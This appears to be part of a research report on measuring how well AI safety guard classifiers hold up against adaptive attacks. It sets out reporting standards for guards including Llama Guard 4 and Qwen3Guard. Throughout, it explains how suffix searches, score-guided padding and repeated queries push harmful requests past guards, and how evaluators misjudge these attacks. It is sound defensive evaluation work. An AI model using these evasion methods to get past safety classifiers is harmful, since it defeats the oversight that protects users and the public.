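For an open guard, evaluators should assume that the attacker has the weights and can therefore compute the scores and gradients. In practice, only computation and the length of the added text limit the attack. The same applies to a hosted service that runs an open guard unchanged, because its query limits don't restrict a search on the attacker's own machine. If the operator has privately fine-tuned the guard, a realistic attacker can practise on the public version and query the modified one.

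A realistic attacker against a private guard on a hosted service sees the guard's verdicts, may know its architecture, and has a stated number of queries and accounts. The attacker should also be allowed to use automated tools and attacks tuned on public models, given what the outside experts achieved against Anthropic's two-stage system. The operator can also run a full-access search internally. If recall were 80% under the realistic limits and 5% with full access, most of the guard's measured protection would depend on attackers being unable to inspect it.

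If a guard's weights might leak, it is safer to plan around the recall measured with full access, because attackers may use the leaked copy long before the operator learns of the leak. Replacing the guard would probably stop some existing suffixes from working, but the leaked copy would still be useful for developing new ones.

Which parts an attacker would need to steal depends on the guard's design. Anthropic's production system scores escalated exchanges by combining the probe's logit, weighted at 0.55, with a separate classifier's logit, weighted at 0.45. An attacker who stole only the separate classifier could not compute the combined score, because the probe needs the chat model's activations. If the chat model's weights were public, that attacker would need only the probe's parameters, which for a linear probe fit in a very small file.

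## When an adaptive recall figure is misleading

An evaluator can grant the attacker realistic access, run a guard-targeted search and still report the wrong recall. The figure is too low if some of the texts that got past the guard were no longer harmful, and too high if the search was poor. The first error is easier to catch because the evaluator can inspect those texts. The second is harder because a search can find nothing for many reasons besides a good guard.

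### Whether the attacked text is still harmful

Recall is calculated only on unsafe texts, but an attack can change what a text asks for. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, point out that a 20-token suffix is long enough to turn a harmful request into a safe one. In their example, the suffix tells the model to refuse and explain why the request is dangerous. A guard that clears the combined text has arguably judged it correctly, but its decision would be a miss in a simple count.

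The text an attacker adds can make a request harmless, and how much this affects the recall figure depends on the kind of text. It can't explain much of the result for Llama Guard 3 8B, which missed 54 of 100 requests after a search added one token to each. A single token is unlikely to have made half of those requests harmless.

Rewording is riskier because the model doing it may refuse, and its refusal may then be labelled as an unsafe prompt. Leong had a language model paraphrase harmful prompts and checked 50 of the results by hand. Between 14% and 20% were refusals. In a set of prompts rewritten in Singlish, 20% to 30% were refusals. If a fifth of the texts labelled unsafe are refusals, a guard that classifies every text correctly will have a measured recall of 80%.

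Test software can also remove the harmful part of a text. Leong's test program cut every text to its first 1,000 characters, which left only the harmless material around the request in 200 of 300 long texts. Even a perfect classifier would have flagged at most a third of that set. Leong discloses both faults and used these collections to test drift alarms, not to measure recall, but the same faults would invalidate a recall test.

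The simplest safeguard is to leave the original request in place, word for word, as Kanwat did. Added text can still cancel a request that remains visible, so someone who doesn't know the guard's verdict should read the whole text and decide what it asks for. A language model can do this for large sets if it played no part in the search. It should also rate the original requests, because a judge that misses 10% of those will wrongly count some attacked versions as no longer harmful. A more direct check is to send the text to a model that rarely refuses and compare its answer with the one it gives to the original request.

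Leong planned a check of this kind for the score-guided rewording attack but did not run it. Only one text got past the guard, and a second model gave it an unsafe score of 1.0, which suggests it was still harmful after rewording.

Suppose a search gets 60 of 100 requests past a guard, and reviewers find that 15 of the 60 are no longer harmful. Counting all 60 as misses gives a recall of 40%. Dropping the 15 gives 40 out of 85, or 47%, which is also wrong because the search stopped on those requests when it found a harmless text. If it had continued, it might have found a harmful text that also got through. Recall against attacks that preserve the harm is therefore between 40%, if the search would have succeeded on all 15, and 55%, if it would have failed on all of them. Finding the actual figure requires building the harm check into the search, so that a candidate counts only if the request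 is still harmful.

### Getting past the guard and getting an answer

A harmful text that gets past the guard still has to produce a harmful answer. The two steps combine as follows:

share of unsafe requests answered harmfully = (1 − recall under attack) × share of missed requests that the chat model answers harmfully

If a guard's recall under attack is 5% and the chat model answers 20% of the unsafe requests the guard misses, 19% of unsafe requests lead to harm. Kanwat measured success only at the guard, and so describes the bypass rates as an upper limit on harm from the whole system. The 19% is the better estimate of risk to the public, but it is a poor measure of the guard, which catches almost nothing in this example. If the operator switched to a chat model that answers 80% of the missed requests, the share leading to harm would rise to 76% with the same guard.

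The grading method can also make a defence look weaker than it is. Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the chat model's response contained none of ten stock refusal phrases. They acknowledge that this does not test whether the response is harmful, and a nonsensical reply would count as a success.

In one of the study's own examples, a defence that randomly alters words and then repairs the text changed a request about breaking into a corporate network into one about logging in to it. The model answered the harmless version. The defence had arguably worked, but counting refusal phrases would classify the result as a failure. The study's attack success rates are therefore best read as rates of non-refusal.

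### Prompts that the guard had already missed

Leong's joint search against two DeBERTa guards shows how much the choice of denominator can matter. Leong tried to lower both guards' scores at once, and 11 of 20 prompts ended below 0.5 on both. But one guard had scored seven of the 20 below 0.5 before the attack, and five of the 11 apparent successes were among those seven. Leong also ran a search against one guard alone, on ten prompts, and checked whether the suffixes also worked on the other.

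| | Search against both guards | Search against one guard |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that ended below 0.5 on both | 11 of 20 (55%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Same count, among prompts that both guards first flagged | 6 of 13 (46%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |

Both rows are correct, but they measure different things. An operator who blocked whatever either guard flagged would have missed 11 of the 20 prompts under attack, for a recall of 45%. That figure should include prompts the guards missed before the attack, but the bypass rate, which is 6 of 13, should exclude them. Putting the 55% miss rate into the formula that converts bypass rate to recall would count those initial misses twice.

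The samples are too small for the nine-point difference to mean much statistically. The 95% intervals are 23% to 71% for 6 of 13 and 34% to 74% for 11 of 20. But the error is systematic and grows with the number of clean misses. It was tiny in Leong's main experiment, where 49 of 100 prompts ended below the threshold and two had started there. It was far larger in the test of transfer between versions of one guard, where most of the apparent successes were clean misses.

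### What ordinary added text does

A classifier may miss a harmful request simply because other text surrounds it. If so, it is wrong to attribute the whole fall in recall to the design of the attack. A study can test for this by surrounding the requests with text that nobody designed as an attack and measuring how many the classifier misses.

In Kanwat's control, the score-guided search had the same budget but could add only ordinary, harmless text before the request, after it or on both sides. The table compares this control with weaker ones and with the full search.

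| Text added to the request | Original Shieldstral | Retrained Shieldstral |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed harmless filler, appended | 0 of 75 missed | Not reported |
| First harmless text, drawn before any score was seen | 28% missed (17–42%) | 6% missed (2–16%) |
| Harmless text chosen by score | 35 of 50 missed (56–81%) | 26 of 50 missed (39–65%) |
| Full score-guided search | 50 of 50 missed | 47 of 50 missed |

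The test with a single filler wrongly suggested that harmless text has no effect. Part of the gap between 0% and 28% may come from the choice of requests, because the filler test used only requests that the guard had scored above 0.9, while the other tests used a cut-off of 0.5. Position probably matters too, since the filler always came after the request, whereas every text that succeeded against the retrained guard in the plain-text search had some material before the request.

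Choosing by score raised the miss rate on the original guard from 28% to 70%. That is a large increase, but the guard still caught 15 of the 50 requests, whereas 300 independent attempts would have got practically all of them through.

Retraining helped much more against the first harmless text tried than against the best one found by searching. An evaluator who tried only one text per request would have seen misses fall from 28% to 6% and concluded that retraining had nearly solved the problem. With a search, misses fell only from 70% to 52%.

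The low recall figures still count real misses, since the harmful request is unedited and the guard overlooks it because of harmless text nearby. But the control changes the diagnosis. Harmless text was enough on 26 of the 47 requests that the full search got past the retrained guard, so a repair aimed only at the original attack would leave about half of the problem in place.

Leong ran another useful control, using as many random tokens as the optimised suffix had. Llama Guard 3 and the guard under attack disagreed strongly on 37 of 49 prompts with optimised suffixes and on 6 of 49 with random ones. This is good evidence that the optimised suffixes had an effect that random text does not. But comparing bypass rates requires the share of prompts that random tokens would push below the threshold, which this control doesn't give.

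### Weak searches

A guard can also look strong because the search used to test it was badly designed. Chen and colleagues measured how much individual design choices matter, using an 8-billion-parameter language model behind a filter that blocks improbable text. They ran each version of their search three times on the same 50 harmful requests.

| Version of the search | Success in three runs | Average |
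|---|---|---|
| Whole defended system, 100 steps | 90%, 88%, 86% | 88.0% |
| Chat model only, filter left out of the search | 2%, 0%, 22% | 8.0% |
| Tokens in the search not matched to those the model reads | 16%, 4%, 8% | 9.3% |
| Gradients used to propose token swaps | 42%, 82%, 4% | 42.7% |
| Every request started from the same suffix | 46%, 32%, 30% | 36.0% |
| Whole defended system, up to 500 steps | 98%, 100%, 100% | 99.3% |

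In the second row, the attacker used a mismatched loss, optimising against the chat model even though a filter stood in front of it. Attack success fell from 88% to 8%. Someone who saw only that row would credit the defence with stopping 92% of attacks, although the defence was the same in every row.

The next row shows a more mundane failure, in which the attacker optimises one input and tests another. The search works on tokens, but the finished suffix reaches the model as text, which the model's software may split into different tokens. Leong's 1,000-character limit caused a similar fault. It removed the suffix from 4 of 22 successful attacks before the guard scored them. The guard then scored those four attacks between 0.75 and 1.00, so a recall test would have counted them as detections.

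More access makes stronger attacks possible, but a particular search that uses gradients can still do worse than one that ignores them. The search in the gradient row did far worse on average, and its success rate ranged from 4% to 82% across three runs. An evaluator who made only the third run would have reported that the defence stopped 96% of attacks. When results vary this much with the random seed, a single failed search is almost no evidence of robustness.

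If a larger search budget still raises attack success, as it did here from 88% to 99.3%, the shorter search had not reached the highest success rate possible against the guard. Existing attack methods may not reach it either. A stronger automated search raised measured success against gpt-oss-safeguard-20B from at most 10% with existing methods to as much as 40%.

Recall that doesn't change when the attack runs for more steps can also mislead, because the search may be faulty. Leong ran the joint search four times longer on ten prompts, and it still failed on the three where it had failed before. But Leong acknowledges that the program calculated the combined gradient incorrectly when the two guards represented tokens differently, so the longer run may only have repeated the error.

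### Saturated scores and losses that stop too early

Even a correctly calculated gradient can be nearly useless when the guard is very confident. The slope of the unsafe probability with respect to the margin is

dP/dm = P × (1 − P)

The slope of P with respect to the margin is 0.25 at P = 0.5 and about 0.0001 at P = 0.9999, which is 2,500 times smaller. Lowering the margin by a full unit from P = 0.9999 therefore reduces P by less than 0.0002, although the attacker has made real progress.

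Using P in the attack loss shrinks every candidate's gradient by the same factor. If the search targets only the guard, the ranking of candidates stays the same until the differences are lost to rounding. The effect is worse when the guard's loss is added to the chat model's in a weighted sum, because the chat model's part may change by whole units while the guard's part hardly moves. The search then works almost entirely on the chat model. A sign of this problem is a chat loss that falls steadily while the guard's margin stays where it began. Using the margin instead of P avoids the problem.

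A loss can also reach its minimum before the text gets past the guard. Leong tested an attacker who wants to evade one guard without causing a second guard to disagree with it. If A is the first guard's unsafe probability and B the second's, the loss was

L = A + λ × (B − A)²

with λ, the weight on disagreement, set to 2. Suppose the second guard stays fully confident, so that B = 1. The loss then depends only on A:

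| A | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 0.50 | 1.000 |
| 0.25 | 1.375 |

The loss is lowest at A = 0.75, where the first guard still flags the text at a threshold of 0.5. Reducing A further increases the loss. In general, the minimum is at A = B − 1/(2λ), if that value is between 0 and 1.

The experiment matched this closely. The first guard still flagged 14 of the 20 prompts when the search ended, and nine of those had final scores between 0.745 and 0.758. When Leong varied λ from 0.5 to 8 on a new set of 20 prompts, the share still flagged rose from 25% to 60%, even though only the attacker's loss had changed.

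The 70% is a fair result for an attacker who uses only that loss, and Leong presents it as a property of one fixed objective. Reading it as the first guard's adaptive recall would be a mistake, because an attacker could drop the penalty once A reached 0.75, or replace it with one that applies only when the guards give different verdicts.

### Defences that alter the input at random

Some defences randomly change a text before judging it, for example by blanking out a tenth of its tokens. This is meant to stop a carefully tuned suffix from working while usually leaving the request itself recognisable.

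Chen and colleagues tested three randomised defences and four fixed ones on three chat models. The fixed defences, which work the same way every time, were a filter for improbable text and three methods that add protective text to the prompt. They tuned 20-token suffixes against each combination of model and defence, and measured robustness as the share of responses that contained a stock refusal phrase. Robustness was 0% in 11 of the 12 combinations with a fixed defence and 2% in the other, compared with 62% to 88% for the randomised defences.

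These numbers measure refusals by a chat model rather than a guard's recall, but the contrast matters for guards because the same random changes can be made to a guard's input. Chen and colleagues argue that a 20-token suffix should be able to change a detector's verdict on most requests, and that the randomness probably stopped their search from finding such suffixes. They therefore do not take the contrast as proof that randomised defences are much better.

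Suppose a guard gives a verdict on each random copy of a text, and a token swap lowers the share of copies flagged from 50% to 49%. If the attacker tests ten copies of each version, the difference between the two results has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, which is far too large to detect a one-point improvement. Reducing the standard error to one point takes about 5,000 copies of each version. An attacker with a smaller budget chooses among swaps almost at random and fails, even if an effective suffix exists. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found a similar problem in image classification.

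Randomness can also help an attacker. If the guard judges a single random copy each time, and each text has a 20% chance of getting through, a text sent ten times has an 89% chance of getting through at least once. Recall would be 80% when measured on one attempt per text, but 11% against an attacker who can send each text ten times. Averaging over many copies before giving a verdict would prevent this, but the guard would have to run many times on every prompt.

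### Upper limits from attacks and lower limits from proofs

Recall measured under an attack is only an upper limit on true adaptive recall. A certificate works from the other side. It is a mathematical proof that no change within stated limits can push a text's score below the threshold. For the same guard, threshold and permitted changes,

certified recall ≤ true adaptive recall ≤ recall measured under an attack

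where certified recall is the share of unsafe texts that have such a proof. Better attacks lower the right-hand figure and better proofs raise the left-hand one.

Chen and colleagues certify detectors that use random changes, and the simplest case takes only a few steps. The guard blanks out each token independently with probability β, and its score is the share of random copies that the detector judges harmful. Call this score p for the original text. An attacker replaces d tokens. In a fraction βᵈ of copies, all d of those tokens happen to be blank, so the detector sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. In the worst case, it judges all the other copies of the attacked text harmless. Those other copies make up 1 − βᵈ of the total, so they can account for at most that much of the original score, and therefore

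score after the attack ≥ p − (1 − βᵈ)

With β = 0.1 and p = 0.95, the guaranteed score after one token is replaced is 0.95 − 0.9 = 0.05. After two replacements, the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. Even an original score of 1 guarantees only 0.1 after one replacement. At a threshold of 0.5, this method can't certify any text against even one changed token unless the guard blanks out at least half of all tokens.

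The published certificates therefore depend on a very low threshold. Chen and colleagues report certifying a detector built on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 replaced tokens, using a similar scheme that swaps tokens for random ones. The threshold was 0.000046, so the guard flags a text if about one random copy in 22,000 looks harmful. They chose it using harmless prompts but say that this does not independently establish the false-positive rate. Across six detector set-ups, the average number of certified replacements fell from about 1.6 at that threshold to less than 1 at 0.01, and to zero at 0.1 and 0.5.

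The method also has a practical drawback, because certifying each prompt took a million random copies. An operator would need fewer, but still tens of thousands, to tell whether the harmful share is above or below one in 22,000.

Their separate figure for suffixes, an average of 6.41 tokens for a detector built on Llama 3 8B, covers only replacements within a padded region at the end of the prompt. It does not cover suffixes of arbitrary length, and the guarantees exclude insertions and deletions. This figure and the 62% to 88% robustness results cannot be used together as lower and upper bounds on the true recall, because the robustness results allow 20 added tokens and count refusals by a chat model.

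A certificate can also be large because the guard can't read most of the prompt. In the suffix test, the guard always read the first ten tokens unchanged. When it completely randomised the rest, nothing in that part could affect the verdict, so no suffix could fool the guard and the certified number of replacements became infinite.

Certified recall can also mislead when edits remove the harm from a request. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand how many tokens someone could change in each request without removing its unsafe meaning, and the average was 2.12. One detector was certified to keep flagging requests with up to 2.76 changed tokens on average. If the estimates are right, the certificate guarantees false alarms for at least some requests, because the detector will keep flagging the text after the harm has gone.

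### A detector that fired on all 100 attacked prompts

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* reports an adaptive result that looks exceptionally good. Its defence uses a small detector to read the internal activations of Falcon-Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter language model without attention. When the detector's score for a prompt passes a threshold, a gate pushes the model's activations towards refusal for the whole answer. Under an attack that tuned its suffix against the defence, the detector fired on all 100 prompts, and the attack succeeded 1% of the time, down from 15%.

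With 100 prompts, the 95% interval for the detector's recall is 96% to 100%. But the interval describes adaptive recall only if the search tried to lower the detector's score. The paper calls the suffix "optimized through the gate", which could mean a search to lower that score, a search for a compliant answer with the gate installed, or a combination of the two. Its threat model allows the attacker to optimise against the detector but doesn't specify which loss the search used.

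The difference matters because the gate pushes with a fixed strength when the detector's score is above the threshold and not at all when it is below, so a search that optimises only for a compliant answer gets no guidance from the gate on how to lower the score. The attacker could solve this by using a smooth version of the gate during the search, so that the push weakens as the score falls, or by adding the detector's score to the loss.

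The paper reports that the same attack eroded the detector on a model that uses attention. This is some evidence that the attack did put pressure on the detector, which makes the Falcon-Mamba result more interesting than an ordinary non-adaptive test. But the search seems to have been weak on Falcon-Mamba itself. The starting figure of 15% is apparently its success rate without the gate, whereas a fixed attack with readable text succeeded 98% of the time on the same ungated model. A search that does so much worse than fixed text against an undefended model is a poor test of any defence.

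In the paper, a rule that returns a fixed refusal whenever the detector fires worked as well as the gate, so the gate adds nothing to the detector's protection. An attacker therefore has to lower the detector's score, and the most informative check would be to compare that score before and after the search. If the loss included the score and the search lowered it substantially without reaching the threshold, the detector would have withstood a real attempt to evade it. If the loss left the score out, the 100% recall was measured on an attack that didn't target the detector.

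## How to report a guard's performance

None of the official reports on three prominent open guards includes a search for text that evades the guard, so even an adaptive test with an unclear objective is more than they offer.

### What developers disclose now

The three guards are Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. All date from 2025 and appear to be the latest in their series. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark published in August, lists no newer version of any of them, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama Guard 4 as the company's latest safeguard model. The table also includes Llama Prompt Guard 2, Meta's small attack detector.

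| Guard | Clean detection | False-positive rate | Known jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Recall of 69% in English and 43% in seven other languages | 11% and 3% | No result |
| Qwen3Guard | F1 on many test sets, recall only in a graph covering four of them | Not given | No separate result |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | F1 on two test sets, accuracy on a third | Not given | Tested as a chat model, not as a classifier |
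| Llama Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Not applicable, since it looks only for attacks | 1% | Recall of 97.5% |

Of the first three, only Llama Guard 4 is reported with both recall and a false-positive rate. The figures in Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* model card are for responses in an in-house test set, and the card gives neither the size of the set nor the threshold. Recall and the false-positive rate are both lower in languages other than English, so a reader can't tell whether the guard is worse at recognising harm in those languages or just flags less overall. Meta warns that adversarial attacks may bypass the guard.

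Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) relies on F1, which doesn't show the false-positive rate and depends on the share of test texts that are harmful. A guard with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate has an F1 of 90% if half the texts are harmful, but only 47% if 5% are. The report lists recall in only one table, which covers detecting refusals rather than harm.

Qwen3Guard labels some texts "controversial", and an operator can treat these as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Qwen Team reports an average F1 of 90.0 for the 8-billion-parameter version on seven sets of English prompts, but that average uses whichever mode did better on each set. Using strict mode on all seven sets gives 86.2, and using loose mode gives 86.3. Both are below the 87.0 that Qwen Team reports for an older guard, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B.

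Qwen Team sensibly offers two modes because the test sets follow different policies on borderline content. An operator with a strict policy can choose strict mode, but has to choose the mode before seeing the labels. Picking the better mode afterwards is equivalent to setting the threshold on the test set. Qwen Team also acknowledges that performance "may degrade under sophisticated, targeted attacks", but does not measure by how much.

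OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) is the easiest of the reports to misread, because its jailbreak test treated the guard as a chatbot. The test measured how often the guard avoided writing something harmful, not how often it would flag a jailbreak. The smaller model avoided unsafe output on 91.6% to 96.3% of prompts, depending on the category.

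OpenAI is clear about this, and argues that robustness to jailbreaks matters less for these models because the recommended uses are internal. That is reasonable for chat, but a guard inside a company may still have to judge text that an attacker wrote. The most relevant test may be one where a user message tried to make the model print a phrase that its system message had forbidden. The smaller model resisted 51.2% of the time. Text under review could similarly contain instructions about which verdict to give, but the report doesn't test this.

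Prompt Guard 2 is the only one of the four guards with a reported recall at a fixed false-positive rate. Meta trained it on a large collection of known attacks and measured its 97.5% recall on a fixed test set, so that figure doesn't measure recall against attackers who adapt to the guard. Anthropic's reports on its hosted classifiers come closer to this, because they state what access the testers had, how many hours they spent and how many queries they sent. But the reports mostly count successful jailbreaks, and those counts can't be converted into recall.

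### One threshold, four measurements

A single table could fix most of these problems. The evaluator first sets the threshold on safe texts that are not in the test set, for example at the lowest value that flags no more than 1% of them. The threshold then stays the same for every row. The figures below are for an imaginary guard tested on 400 unsafe requests:

| Row | Text added to each request | Recall (95% interval) | False-positive rate on safe texts with the same kind of addition |
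|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 91% (88–93%) | 1% |
| Non-adaptive | Public templates, and suffixes tuned only on chat models | 85% (81–88%) | 6% |
| Transferred | Suffixes tuned on a different guard | 75% (71–79%) | 4% |
| Adaptive | Best addition found by a search on this guard's score | 12% (9–16%) | 3% |

Suffixes tuned on chat models are also transferred in the wider sense, but keeping them in the second row stops the categories from overlapping.

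The last column matters because a guard can get high recall under attack by flagging anything unusual, as IBM's Granite Guardian did with look-alike characters. Measuring the false-positive rate only on clean text would have missed this. For the adaptive row, the evaluator can attach the attack's final additions to safe requests and count how many of those requests the guard flags.

The differences between rows help an operator decide what to do. In this example, most of the loss in recall appears only when the attacker can search on the guard itself, so hiding scores and limiting queries might help considerably. If recall in the transferred row were already 15%, those measures would achieve little, because attacks developed on another guard would already evade this one most of the time.

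If the developer lowers the threshold after seeing the adaptive result, the old attacks no longer test the guard properly. The developer therefore needs to search for attacks again at the new threshold and report the results in a new table.

### What has to accompany the adaptive row

An adaptive recall of 12% means little without a description of the search. This is roughly the minimum, with example entries for the imaginary guard:

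| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Access | Score returned for every query, threshold known, no gradients |
| Objective | Lower the guard's margin while leaving the request word for word |
| Budget | 1,000 guard queries per request, at most 50 added tokens |
| Restarts | Five, sharing the 1,000 queries, with the best result counted |
| Stopping rule | Stop when a harmful text scores below the threshold or the queries run out |
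| Sample | 400 requests drawn at random from a named collection, including any the guard missed when clean |

Restarts are easy to report ambiguously. "1,000 queries and five restarts" could mean 1,000 queries in total or 5,000. Chen and colleagues found that the same search can give very different results from run to run, so restarts also matter a great deal.

An evaluation has one stopping rule for the search on each request and another for the evaluator's work on new attacks. An evaluator who keeps trying new attacks until the guard fails will report lower recall than one who stops at the first reassuring result. Kanwat's study would have looked far more reassuring without the score-guided search added after the first results. If the evaluator writes down the planned attacks beforehand and labels later ones as additions, readers can see which approach the evaluator took.

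The sample of requests needs the same care, because choosing only requests that the guard scores above 0.9 makes evasion harder, while including requests it already misses lowers recall before the attacker's search begins.

A single budget also hides how quickly a guard fails, so the adaptive row should come with a curve:

recall(B) = share of unsafe texts the guard has flagged in every version the attacker tried, up to B queries

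The versions include the original text, so recall(0) is clean recall. The evaluator can get the whole curve from one run by recording the query at which each request first got through. Here are two imaginary guards:

| Guard queries per request | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 95% | 40% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| Guard B | 95% | 93% | 81% | 40% | 10% |

Reporting only the last column would make the guards look equally weak. On a hosted service that could enforce a limit of 100 queries on attackers, guard B would catch 81% of unsafe requests, while guard A would catch 12%. If anyone can download the guards, the main difference is how long an attack takes.

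Guard B's recall is still falling at 10,000 queries, so a larger budget would probably lower it further. Guard A's has levelled off, either because the remaining requests are hard to disguise or because the search is stuck. The early part of a curve can also overstate a guard's recall under a small budget, because a search planned for 10,000 queries may spend its first 100 exploring. An operator who relies on a tight query limit should therefore ask for a separate search designed for that limit.

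### Averages, small samples and mixed traffic

Even complete results can mislead when condensed into one number. Suppose a guard flags 100 unsafe texts in their original form, and an evaluator then tries three attacks on each. If every attack gets 30 texts past the guard, average detection is 70%. But the number of texts the guard flags under all three attacks could be anywhere from 70, if the same 30 texts get through each time, to 10, if each attack succeeds on a different 30.

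| Overlap between the three attacks | Average detection | Texts flagged under every attack |
|---|---|---|
| All three clear the same 30 texts | 70% | 70 |
| Successes are independent | 70% | About 34 |
| Each clears a different 30 texts | 70% | 10 |

In the last case, an attacker who can try all three attacks on each text gets 90 of the 100 texts through. Detection in the per-item worst case is therefore 10%, although average detection across the attacks is still 70%. Both percentages count only texts that the guard flags when clean, so with clean recall of 90% they correspond to recall of 9% and 63%.

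Developers should report both figures, because attackers differ in how many attempts they get. The worst-case figure can fall but cannot rise as the evaluator adds attacks, so a guard tested on 30 attacks may look worse than a similar guard tested on three. Publishing the result for each text and attack, without the attack text, would let readers recalculate the worst case for any set of attacks that the evaluations share.

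Small samples cause a different mistake. If a search fails on all 20 requests in a test, the measured bypass rate is zero, but the true rate could be substantial. With no successes in n trials, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, is

upper limit = 3.84 / (n + 3.84)

where 3.84 is 1.96 squared. For 20 trials this is 3.84/23.84, or about 16%. With clean recall of 90%, adaptive recall could therefore be as low as 75%. Bringing the upper limit down to 5% takes 73 trials without a success, and 1% takes about 380.

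Those trials have to be independent. Twenty rewordings of four requests carry less information than 20 separate requests, and 20 restarts on one request give almost no information about the others. The interval accounts only for random variation in which requests the evaluator sampled. If a bug broke the attack search, 380 failed attacks would still produce a very narrow interval around a meaningless result.

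The third problem is how to combine ordinary and adaptive recall. If a guard catches 95% of ordinary unsafe requests and 5% of adaptive ones, and a is the share of unsafe traffic that is adaptive, then

overall recall = 0.95 × (1 − a) + 0.05 × a

Overall recall is 94.1% if 1% of the harmful traffic comes from attackers who adapt to the guard, and 50% if half of it does. The guard is the same in both cases, so a developer who reports only overall recall is partly reporting a guess about how much of the harmful traffic will come from such attackers.

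An operator can't easily estimate a, the share of unsafe requests that are adaptive, from the guard's own records. Suppose half of 1,000 unsafe requests are adaptive, and the guard flags 475 of the 500 ordinary ones and 25 of the 500 adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks then make up only 5% of the flagged requests, so a reviewer could conclude that they are rare. Estimating a properly requires a sample of the traffic that the guard let through.

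The combined figure also counts every miss equally. With 1% adaptive traffic, the guard misses about 59 of 1,000 unsafe requests, and fewer than ten of those are adaptive. But the operator may worry most about people who work to evade the guard. Reporting the two recalls separately is better, since it lets each operator apply its own estimates of traffic and harm.

### Objections to adaptive reporting

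Adaptive scores are hard to compare between guards because each guard faces a different set of attacked texts, and the result depends on the skill of whoever designed the search. Comparing them also discourages thorough testing. A developer who attacks its own guard thoroughly will publish a worse score than one who makes a half-hearted attempt, so a buyer who compares the two scores would favour the second developer.

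Clean scores have a milder version of the same problem. In Qwen Team's tests, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 98.0 on one set of English prompts and 51.3 on another. Meta leaves competing guards out of its model card on the grounds that they follow different safety policies. But evaluators can't lower a clean score by working harder, so the incentive problem arises only in adaptive testing.

Evaluators could make guards easier to compare by agreeing on a minimum set of search procedures, such as one using the guard's verdicts, one using its scores and one using its gradients. Each search would adapt to the guard being tested, but the requests, budgets and harm checks would be the same for every guard. Developers could report stronger attacks designed for their own guard in a separate row, and buyers would compare only the shared results.

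The weakness of this reply is that developers would start to train against the shared searches, or build guards on which those searches happen to work badly. High recall in the shared row would then mean less, although low recall would still be strong evidence of a problem. Independent evaluators would have to revise the minimum regularly and test some guards with searches the developer hadn't seen. Those revisions would make results harder to compare across years, but results from fixed searches that developers have learned to beat aren't much use either.

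Computing time is a weaker objection, at least for searches that use scores. Testing 200 requests with 300 queries each takes at most 60,000 guard calls, whereas Qwen Team trained its guard on more than 1.19 million examples. At the latencies Jeon and colleagues measured for Llama Guard 4, 60,000 calls would take 12 to 15 hours on one machine, while an encoder would need less than 20 minutes. Gradient searches need considerably more computation, but a developer can run one on a random subset and accept a wider interval. Skilled human testers are the main expense, so a small academic project may have to rely on the shared searches alone.

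The objection that reports of adaptive tests may reveal usable attacks deserves more weight. A working suffix for an open guard works on every unmodified copy, and publishing it saves other attackers from having to search for one. Publishing a figure, such as recall falling to 12% after 1,000 queries, helps attackers far less, because they can already assume that most open guards fail under a search.

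Whoever reports the results can therefore disclose them in stages. They can publish the recall, access, budget and sample straight away, and give the attacked texts only to the guard's developer and a few vetted evaluators. More detail can follow once a repaired version is out. With open guards, releasing that detail may never be safe, because nobody can withdraw copies that operators have already downloaded, and Kanwat's results suggest that the repair may not work.

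Withholding the attack texts prevents outsiders from checking whether the attacked requests were still harmful. A named independent reviewer could check this using the full set. The developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of the files, a short fingerprint that would reveal any later change. On balance, these objections justify withholding attack texts and being careful with rankings, but they don't justify leaving out the adaptive row.

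### Rechecking after an update

A reporting table describes one version of a guard at one threshold, and an update elsewhere in the system can make the table inaccurate. This is a particular risk for probes because they read a chat model's internal activations. When the operator replaces the chat model, the probe receives different activations for the same prompt.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the effect. They trained linear probes on one version of a model, set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then swapped in an updated version without changing the probe or the threshold. They made 18 such comparisons, covering 16 public updates. Three of them show how differently an update can turn out:

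| Update | False-positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base model to instruction-tuned | 1.01% to 15.12% | 39.6% to 79.1% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | About 1% to under 0.1% | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | About 1% before and after | 74.3% to 69.7% | 0.979 to 0.975 |

The second update halved recall, but AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, hardly changed after any of the updates. A shift that preserves the order can still greatly change recall and the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold. For example, if harmless prompts have normally distributed scores, a threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. Raising every score by one standard deviation increases the false-positive rate to about 9%, and lowering every score by one standard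 deviation cuts it to about 0.04%.

In the first group of nine comparisons, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight. Most of those updates turned a base model into an instruction-tuned one, a bigger change than a running service would usually make. In the second group, which started almost entirely from instruction-tuned models, the rate doubled in two comparisons and fell by more than half in one. Shire and Kim caution that the groups also differ in data and input format, so the type of update may not explain the contrast.

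Checking the ranking alone would miss nearly all of these changes in the false-positive rate. Across the layers tested in the first group, a rule based on AUROC, which measures only ranking, flagged 1.9% of the cases where the false-positive rate had doubled or halved. A check using the mean and spread of scores on stored harmless prompts flagged 91.8% of those cases and correctly cleared 89.8% of the rest.

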